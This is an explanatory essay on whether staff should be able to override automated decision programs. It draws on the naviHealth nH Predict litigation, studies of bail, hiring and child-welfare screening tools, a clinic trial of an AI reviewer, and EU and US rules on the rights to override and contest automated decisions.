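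naviHealth's program, nH Predict, compared each patient with a database of about six million earlier patients, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It then estimated how many days the patient would need in a nursing home and produced a target discharge date. This is a prediction about a patient rather than a semantic check, so the case is relevant only as an analogy. It does show what can happen to people who are formally free to disagree with a program.

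Case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, gathered the medical records and ran the program. They could recommend more care or an end to payment, and a physician employed by the company made the final decision. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated this in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. They drew on internal documents and interviews with a small number of current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

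In 2021, staff complained internally that the company was ending payment for patients they had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. Former employees told STAT that managers resisted extending care past the predicted date and asked whether people who kept trying needed retraining. One supervisor acknowledged that a physician who kept rejecting extensions might not have been reading everything the case managers wrote. The company said it didn't know of these complaints and that it trained its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

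Several former employees thought the program was useful, both for understanding patients' needs and for getting people home sooner, where most wanted to be. They objected to how managers applied it. A training document told case managers that if a nurse said a patient wasn't safe to leave, they should point out that the prediction already allowed for severity and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. But the question puts the burden of proof on the person who has examined the patient, even though an estimate drawn from similar patients will be too short for many of them.

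According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to patients' combined days, so if the program allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay for no more than 101. A case manager could extend one patient's stay if others left early enough to compensate.

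The margin was much smaller than the extensions some patients needed. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient for whom the program predicted a stay of 13.2 days, but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. If a typical prediction is 17 days, a 1% margin is about 0.17 days per patient, so a 16-day extension would use up the margin for 94 patients.

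Chance alone could also make a case manager miss the target. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but actual stays vary independently around them with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager with 27 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, would exceed the 1% margin about 46% of the time even if they made no mistakes. With 300 patients, this would happen about 36% of the time. For an insurer with 100,000 patients, the chance would be practically zero. Under these assumptions, a 1% margin is sensible for checking the company's overall forecast but unreliable for judging individual case managers.

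In the threshold model, the target adds to c rather than b. Former case managers said that extra days counted against them even if Medicare's rules justified the days, so being right about a patient would not have protected them.

One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload, and the company had put her on a performance plan before firing her. Her account is evidence that the target played a part in her dismissal, but not that she would have kept her job without it. STAT doesn't report how many other people the company disciplined for missing the target.

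Until November 2023, naviHealth's front-line reviewers also couldn't approve rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes. Even if they thought a patient qualified, they had to send the request to a physician. One current and one former employee said the physicians nearly always refused. The company disputed this, although it also said it didn't know its denial rates. It said these cases were complex enough to need a physician, and that an internal review had later found that front-line staff could approve more of them.

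### What the company says, and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth denies using the program to refuse care or encouraging staff to do so. It says that medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News in 2023 that the predicted stays "are estimates only". The company told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. It said that supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed the target, and that they wouldn't apply the target to an individual patient's care.

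Much of this fits what the former employees described. A physician can sign every refusal while the people who prepare the files have a strong reason not to ask for more days. The reference to company-wide data is harder to reconcile with the documents. One listed the 1% figure among an individual case manager's goals for 2023, and another, a staff presentation, tracked the results month by month. Neither shows how much weight supervisors gave the figure, the point on which the company and its former staff disagree most.

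Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the insurer paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The same article traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the plaintiffs, who allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. That would be two appeals per 1,000 refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the other 998.

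The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but in February 2025 he let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise by using the program. The lawsuit therefore depends on something close to the difference between formal and real authority. The company has a simple defence if a physician's signature is enough to keep the promise, but if a physician or other clinician had to exercise judgement, then what happened to staff who disagreed with the prediction matters.

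The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) treats such evidence as relevant. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. The company had wanted to produce performance and pay documents only for medical directors. The court also ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the program's source code, data or rules. It refused the plaintiffs' request for disciplinary records covering every naviHealth employee.

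The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the increase can't be attributed to the program alone. The court did not rule on whether UnitedHealth used the program to decide coverage.

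That was still undecided in September 2026. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the central allegations and points out that the court hasn't certified a class, so the plaintiffs can't yet sue on behalf of other patients. The company had asked in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect alter rates filed with a regulator. The court allowed the change.

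The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the motion to certify a class and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines, so those dates may move. naviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since a 2024 rebrand, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

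### How override records become measures of staff

naviHealth's target measured days, not overrides, but extra days are what a case manager's disagreement with the prediction would produce. The company's records went further than length of stay. Managers audited a log of case managers' conversations about patients, and the staff presentation showed how many patients people handled each day and what share they saw in person. Lynch said her supervisor also told her that too many of her patients were appealing. The company said it asked about appeals so that it could improve its service. For Lynch, however, a patient's decision to challenge a refusal had become a mark against her.

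Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to direct, monitor and evaluate workers. There appears to be no direct study of an organisation that used records of staff overriding a semantic check to measure those staff. The naviHealth case and the Social Security Administration's ability to report Insight use by individual show how this could happen, and it would take little technical work.

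Suppose the benefits agency stores every override with the rule involved, the caseworker's name, the date and the reason. An analyst who groups the entries by rule can see that staff keep overriding the ninety-day rule for relatives who come to help during an illness, and the designer can then amend it. A manager can group the same entries by caseworker to rank who disagrees with the program most often, without collecting new data or changing the form.

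The ranking may be badly misleading. Suppose the ninety-day rule is wrong about 2% of ordinary files and 20% of files in which someone is seriously ill. One caseworker handles 200 ordinary files, and another handles 100 of each kind. If both override every wrong verdict and no others, the first records 4 overrides and the second records 22. A manager who sees only the totals might send the second caseworker for retraining, although both made equally good decisions and the totals differ only because their files did.

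Using the record this way also spoils it for its original purpose. Once the second caseworker knows her total is too high, she has a reason to override only the most obvious errors. Fewer complaints about the ninety-day rule then appear in the data, and the designer may conclude that the rule has improved. Even an audit of the remaining overrides could look encouraging. They will probably be correct more often, because staff have stopped recording the doubtful ones.

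An agency can reach this point without planning to. The designer asks for names so that someone can call a caseworker whose reason is unclear. A team leader later finds the totals useful for annual reviews, and the next year's reviews include an expected range. naviHealth's managers, by contrast, deliberately set their target as a performance goal.

### Reasons to record overrides

An agency that kept no record of overrides would have trouble finding faulty rules. Markey's bill would address this in health care by requiring employers to provide a way to report incorrect or biased AI outputs. It would also keep clinicians who override the AI anonymous and protect them from retaliation.

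The people affected by a decision also have an interest in the record. A family that the caseworker refused against the program's advice should be able to find out why. Records can expose the kind of official who cut young women's grants because the women could sew. If a caseworker overrides the ninety-day rule for families from one neighbourhood and never for those from another, the pattern will show only in a record that connects her decisions. Full anonymity protects a conscientious nurse, but it would also hide this caseworker's pattern.

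A record can help the operator too. If someone questions the payment to the brother's family eighteen months later, a note about the flat and the chemotherapy is the caseworker's best defence. In the threshold model, if writing the note adds 1 unit of effort and lowers the blame, b, from 10 to 4, she needs to be about 53% sure before she overrides, instead of 60%. The note lowers her threshold only if she trusts the people who will read it. If she expects her team leader to count her notes at the end of the year, having to write one gives her another reason not to disagree.

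## Whether human overrides improve decisions

In the housing case, the caseworker is right to override the program. But staff also override programs that are right, and a caseworker who is sure that a brother is only visiting may simply like the family. Whether an agency should let staff override a check depends partly on whether their overrides improve decisions. Researchers have measured this for risk scores and hiring tests but apparently not for semantic checks, so most of the evidence is again by analogy.

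The case for limiting discretion rests on track records. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the argument that if an adviser is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers outright, because mixing in your own reasons will lead you away from the truth more often than towards it. Overrides can also bring back the unequal treatment that central rules are meant to prevent. Lange rejects full deference, but some of the best data on real overrides support it.

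### Outcomes that nobody sees

Overrides are hard to judge mainly because one decision often makes it impossible to see what would have happened under the other. In US courts, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right to keep him there.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A program scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. Judges could depart from the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants the program recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

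When a judge releases people against a program's advice, the share who miss court doesn't show whether she did better than the program, because nobody knows how the people she detained would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues applied the best and worst possible assumptions about the detained people and found that the share of judges who did worse than the program could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

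The court's rota assigned defendants to judges more or less at random within each shift, so every judge on a shift saw a similar mix of people. The researchers could therefore use the lenient judges' releases to infer how people detained by stricter judges would probably have behaved. If one judge released everybody with a low score, the misconduct rate among those people would be the rate for the whole low-score group. Where no judge released everybody, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to a 100% release rate.

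Repeating this at different score cutoffs gave an estimate of the program's own performance. Let R be the share of defendants a judge releases and M the share of those who then miss court or are arrested again. Let A(R) be the misconduct rate the program would have produced by releasing the same share, lowest scores first. The effect of the judge's discretion is

M − A(R)

A positive number means she released riskier people than the program would have. Holding R fixed matters because a judge who overrides the program may just be more lenient than its designers, which is a difference in values, not an error about risk. If she ranks defendants in the same order as the program, her result is zero however often she overrides it.

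Employers have a similar problem, since an applicant who never got the job has no record of performance in it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

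The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while someone with a higher one went unhired. A manager who hired one yellow applicant and passed over ten greens had made ten exceptions. They divided the count by the largest number possible given the applicants and vacancies, so 0% means the manager always followed the ratings and 100% means the manager always went against them. The average was 22%. They then compared how long the hires stayed. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training.

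This design can show whether managers who make more exceptions end up with worse hires, but not how each rejected applicant would have done. Because the firms' data didn't record job offers, a yellow hire may also look like an exception when every green applicant had turned the job down.

### Overrides that made decisions worse

About 90% of the bail judges did worse than the program. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the program had released the same share, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. That figure is less certain because its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be below half.

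The 90% figure held up better. It hardly changed when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, or when they relied less on extrapolation. Against a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 keeps the 90% figure.

Release rates also varied between judges, from just over 70% to more than 95%. Among judges with the same release rate, misconduct rates differed by 6.6 percentage points between those near the top of the range and those near the bottom. Because the rota decided which judge a defendant saw, his chance of release depended substantially on luck.

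The study's misconduct rates are easy to misread because they cover only released defendants. The rate was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have fallen to 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. But the judges released only 83% of defendants, so the number of cases would have risen even as the rate fell. Of every 1,000 defendants, about 132 were released and then missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 147 if all 1,000 had been released. Many people would accept about 15 more cases of misconduct in exchange for jailing 170 fewer people.

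The hiring managers' exceptions also tended to go badly. Introducing the test lengthened the average job by about a quarter. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, one standard deviation more exceptions were associated with jobs that were about 6% shorter. The test increased log job length by 0.23 at locations with an average level of exceptions, but by only about 0.09, less than half as much, at locations one standard deviation above average.

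Hoffman and colleagues checked whether the exceptions might have been good choices from weak groups of applicants. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same place a month or more later, so their work records were available. Green and yellow applicants who had been passed over for a red stayed roughly 12% to 14% longer than the red did. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, though that estimate is imprecise. The managers also did not seem to be trading longer stays for better work, since output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires, did not appear to rise with exceptions.

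This is still weaker evidence than the bail study, because nobody assigned managers or exceptions at random. The researchers warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would worsen the decisions of those who know something useful. The job was also simple, and hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

Pressure to follow recommendations doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a later study of bail, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior. The judges were presumably more worried about blame, but defendants' misconduct barely changed, because the judges hadn't become better at telling which recommendations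 were right.

### What the better judges knew

The other 10% of bail judges did better than the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the program used, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. Experience, political party and legal training didn't distinguish them either, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. Their skill seems to have been real, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

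The better and weaker judges apparently differed in how they used facts that the program ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances when they decided whether to set money bail, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which does little to predict risk. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain the next low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

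The judges' working conditions gave them little chance to learn facts the program lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The caseworker, by contrast, has visited the brother's family twice. A bail judge is more like a supervisor at the benefits agency who approves or refuses payments from the file.

The law also gave the judges a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. A judge with other aims would look unskilled by this measure, so the researchers examined defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the program. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities in release than the program did, but they weren't giving up accuracy to do so, because the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.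 A benefits agency has several aims that are harder to measure, and a caseworker could do badly on one because she was pursuing another.

### When the machine was wrong

The bail study compares judges with a program that worked as its designers intended. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers could study how people used a faulty program.

Call screeners at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate the risk that each child will be removed from home and the risk that the hotline will get another call about the child. It converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the family. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool marked the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener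 could decline to investigate only if a supervisor approved.

For some time after the launch, faulty database queries gave the tool zeros in place of the correct values. Many scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the original and corrected versions. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because the screeners had no choice about those.

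The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the faulty scores on their screens. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of calls to investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. They sent calls that the tool should have marked mandatory to investigation about equally often whether the screen showed a low score or a high one.

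Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, where the tool marked calls for mandatory investigation. Overriding it there required a supervisor's consent, which screeners often got. They investigated 66% of all mandatory calls and overrode the tool on the other third or so. The consent rule therefore left room to correct errors, but screeners still investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had marked mandatory by mistake. Some of those families may have deserved an investigation for reasons unrelated to the score.

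These results don't prove that the screeners noticed a fault. They may have relied on the call and the records as they always had, and ended up close to the correct score because it was based on the same facts. Either way, the result for families was much the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still find the correct information in the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who start after a tool arrives may not have that second advantage.

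Some evidence also suggests that the screeners chose well by a standard other than the score. When screeners sent them a call whose score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families, compared with 15% for other calls with scores in that range. But investigators' decisions are human judgements too, and nobody visited the families whom the screeners turned away.

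Human oversight did much worse in an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, and they were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The result probably differs from Allegheny's because a screener can notice when a wrong score conflicts with the record they have open, whereas an operator who handles one applicant at a time can't see a bias that shows up only across many cases.

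### Fairness, and who benefits from an investigation

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and other universities used the Allegheny data to study whether screeners made the tool's results fairer. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with corrected data from the county. The table compares the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child the tool rated high risk and no others.

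| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Screeners kept the gap much smaller than the tool alone would have. This is partly because they investigated fewer children of both races, and lower rates tend to produce smaller gaps. But the ratio also narrowed. Under the hypothetical rule, a Black child would have been about 36% more likely than a white child to face an investigation, compared with about 16% under the screeners. The table also shows that the gap barely changed after the tool was introduced, so the screeners prevented automation from widening the existing disparity but did little to reduce it.

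A smaller gap doesn't show that the decisions were right. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the screeners, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the screeners were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures show which was better. Accuracy here meant correctly predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict, such as placement in foster care, but the screeners were deciding whether a call needed an investigation. An investigation can also lead to a placement, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it.

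A randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county avoided much of this difficulty. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose which families' risk scores teams of social workers could see. The trial covered 4,681 observations, and the workers could still decide which families to investigate. The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

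Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Children with high scores were no more likely than before to be investigated, so the teams weren't simply following the scores. The workers' notes suggest that, with the score, they didn't have to piece together a family's history and had more time to discuss what had changed. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases.

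Grimon and Mills's explanation is that the score predicts how much danger a child is in, but a worker also has to judge how much good an investigation would do. A child may score high because of a long family history that the agency already knows about, while a child with a lower score may have a new adult in the home. In that case, a rule that forced staff to investigate the highest scores would send them where an investigation would do less good, even if every score were accurate. The researchers estimate that such a rule would probably have done worse than the workers did on both harm and fairness, but the trial didn't test this, because no family in it faced a mandatory threshold.

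The trial measured the effect of showing people a score, not the effect of each decision to override it, so some overrides may have been mistakes. The trial is still the strongest evidence here that human discretion and a machine can work well together, because it used random assignment and measured an outcome that could be observed whatever the agency decided.

### Averages across many experiments

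The bail judges and the social workers got opposite results with similar tools. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, suggests why. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI on their own, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were typical of tasks that involved making decisions, while those that involved creating something showed more promise.

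Grimon and Mills consider their trial consistent with this because the social workers in it had information the tool lacked and understood what went into the score. The bail judges had little information of their own to add.

The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are old. Stronger systems should be better alone on more tasks, so a person's changes should do harm on more tasks too. But that depends on the system having the relevant facts. A more capable model will summarise the housing file better, but its summary will still leave out the flat in the other town if nobody wrote it down.

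### A check on clinicians' own decisions

In all these studies, a machine advises and a person decides whether to follow the advice. A 2025 study at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the order. Clinicians made their own decisions, and a language model called AI Consult reviewed those decisions during the visit and gave a green, yellow or red response. A red response was a soft stop openly aimed at the clinicians, who had to look at it before they could continue but could then leave their decision unchanged.

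The study, by staff of Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients reported no statistically significant difference in whether they felt better. OpenAI supplied the model and had an interest in the result. The reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement could reflect fuller notes.

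The result is good evidence that a check on people's work can reduce their errors without taking the decision away from them. It doesn't show whether a hard stop would have prevented more errors or caused new ones, because the clinics didn't try one. Staff at these clinics also often had to treat a wide range of illnesses without a specialist to ask, and a second opinion is likely to be most useful in that situation.

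### When to leave the choice open

Lange, a philosopher, proposes that people should normally defer to a machine with a proven record unless the question lies outside the field in which the machine has been validated, there are signs of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable human or machine disagrees, or the person has evidence the machine probably didn't consider. This is a proposal and not a finding, but it can be compared with the data.

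The Allegheny screeners fit it well, because the machine was making repeated errors and they had records that contradicted it. The fourth exception is harder to apply. The weaker bail judges also had facts that the program hadn't considered, such as a defendant's out-of-state address, and using those facts made their decisions worse. An operator's new information helps only if it bears on the question, and people are evidently poor at telling when it does.

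The case for binding rules is stronger where the operator works from the same file as the machine, the organisation has one measurable aim, and someone has tested the rule against later outcomes. A dose limit or an income calculation can meet these conditions. Overrides are more useful where the operator has met the person or can inspect the original records, and where a fault in the machine would show up in a single case. Some faults appear only across many cases, so someone has to examine many cases to find them, whether people or machines make the individual decisions.

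The ninety-day rule fails one of the conditions for binding staff because it has no track record in the sense that Lange's argument requires. The bail program and the hiring test had earned some deference by predicting events that people could later observe. But whether the brother belonged to the household in March depends on how the agency's policy should be read, and no later event will reveal the answer. The agency could find out how often the rule is wrong only by having people with authority over the policy read a sample of files, including those in which no caseworker objected.

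The caseworker's position is fairly strong by these standards, because what she learned on her visits bears directly on an exception that the policy manual allows. A colleague who had only read the file and felt that the family deserved a break would be more like the bail judges, and the agency would have better grounds for holding him to the rule.

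## Legal rights to override and contest

The caseworker and the mother both have reason to object to the ninety-day verdict, but they need different rights. The caseworker needs the right to set the verdict aside while she is working on the file, without being penalized for it later. The mother needs the right to know why the agency refused her and to make somebody review the decision. The caseworker's power to override the program doesn't help the mother if the caseworker agrees with it, and even if the mother wins an appeal after six months, the caseworker still faces a locked form when the next family applies.

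Neither the EU laws below nor the main US bill mentions semantic checks. Whether they cover such checks depends on definitions that lawmakers wrote with other software in mind. No court appears to have ruled on this.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Who must comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Staff who oversee a high-risk system | Its provider and the organisation using it | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
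| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The organisation using the system | Not postponed, but hard to use yet |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People affected by a decision | The organisation responsible for the data | Applies |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Staff who oversee automated decisions | Digital labour platforms | Four states met the deadline |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Platform workers | Digital labour platforms | Four states met the deadline |
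| Right to Override Act (US) | Health professionals | Their employers, including health plans | Bill, no recorded progress |
| Doctors Not AI Act (US) | Patients | Health insurers | Bill, introduced in September 2026 |

### What the AI Act gives an operator

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. Annex III of the Act lists these uses.

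The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

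Both articles create duties for organisations, and neither is worded as a right that the caseworker could claim herself. Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff, so the agency could name three supervisors as overseers, leave two hundred caseworkers with locked forms, and argue that it had complied. Neither article limits how long an override may take or forbids an employer from punishing someone for making one.

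Article 14 restricts the operator instead in one situation, when a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, finds a match. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

Whether Article 14 applies to the ninety-day check depends partly on how the agency bought it. If a vendor sells the summariser and the check as one product, the check's verdict is an output of that product, and an overseer must be able to reverse it. If the agency bought the check separately, Article 14 applies only if the check itself qualifies as a high-risk AI system. The Act's definition of AI covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and the recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules people wrote. A check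 like AWS's, which uses language models to translate text, probably qualifies as AI, but a hand-coded test of whether someone has stayed more than ninety days probably doesn't.

If the check falls outside the Act, the result in the brother's case could be odd. Article 14 would entitle an overseer to overrule the AI summary, which the caseworker thinks is right, but not the disputed verdict.

The Act might exempt even an AI-based check. Its exemption covers some systems on the Annex III list that don't materially influence decisions, including software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The exemption excludes systems that profile people. A check that adds a note in the margin might qualify, but one that stops a payment would have difficulty qualifying, because its purpose is to influence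 the decision.

Grid controllers may get less from the Act than caseworkers do. Annex III covers the safety components of electricity supply, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the 2026 amendments narrowed that term. Software that only assists users or optimises performance doesn't automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. A control-room assistant that answers questions about the network might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if its wrong answers create no such risk.

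The same amendments postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, including those that assess benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU also weakened a separate training duty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now have to support its development. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need to be competent, but not until the postponed rules apply.

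### The mother's right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if an organisation based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes critical infrastructure, and it doesn't cover medical devices unless their use also appears in Annex III.

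Article 86 provides a right to an explanation, but it doesn't oblige the agency to hear the mother's reply or reconsider its decision. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must at least be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively.

For the mother, that depends on whether the explanation includes the check. The agency could truthfully tell her that an AI system summarised her file and a caseworker handled it. She would then look for a mistake in the summary, which has none. The ninety-day rule decided her case, so it should count among the "main elements of the decision" even if a court held that the program applying it wasn't AI. But if the agency left the rule out of its explanation, she would have no way of knowing.

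It is also unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. White & Case and the Future of Privacy Forum both describe the postponement as covering Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether a family refused today has a right to an explanation of a system that the law doesn't yet treat as high-risk.

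An operator can become an affected person. Annex III also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers. So if the agency fed its override records into an AI system that rated caseworkers, a caseworker with a bad rating could use Article 86 to ask how the system had influenced a decision about her job. Once Article 26 applies, her employer would also have to tell staff and their representatives before using such a system. But if a team leader sorted the same records in a spreadsheet without AI, probably neither duty would apply.

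### Decisions that are automated in all but name

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and in one respect broader, because it also covers automated processing that doesn't involve AI, such as the hand-coded ninety-day rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing of their personal data.

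There are three exceptions: where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person has explicitly consented, and where EU or national law authorises it. In the first two, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, which is the most likely for a benefits agency, the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards.

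The agency would first argue that the decision wasn't solely automated because a caseworker handled the file. But European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The caseworker can't change the outcome while the form is locked. A hard stop that weakens the caseworker's position may therefore strengthen the mother's legal position, because it makes the decision an automated one. If a supervisor reads the file and can release the payment, the agency's defence could work again.

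In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar defence from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without an explanation of the score, since the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA, having made no decision, wouldn't have had to.

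A semantic check can create the same gap. The caseworker may be unable to explain why the program counted the brother as a household member, while the vendor can say that it never decides anything. The SCHUFA ruling weakens that defense, but only by analogy, because the court was considering a probability about a person's future payments and its use in contracts. A vendor that only runs software on the agency's behalf also usually has a different legal role from SCHUFA, which controlled its own data. In that case, the mother's claim would be against the agency.

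The ruling doesn't set a percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If staff released only 2 of every 1,000 locked payments, the override record would be useful evidence for a refused family, but not conclusive, since the verdicts might usually have been right.

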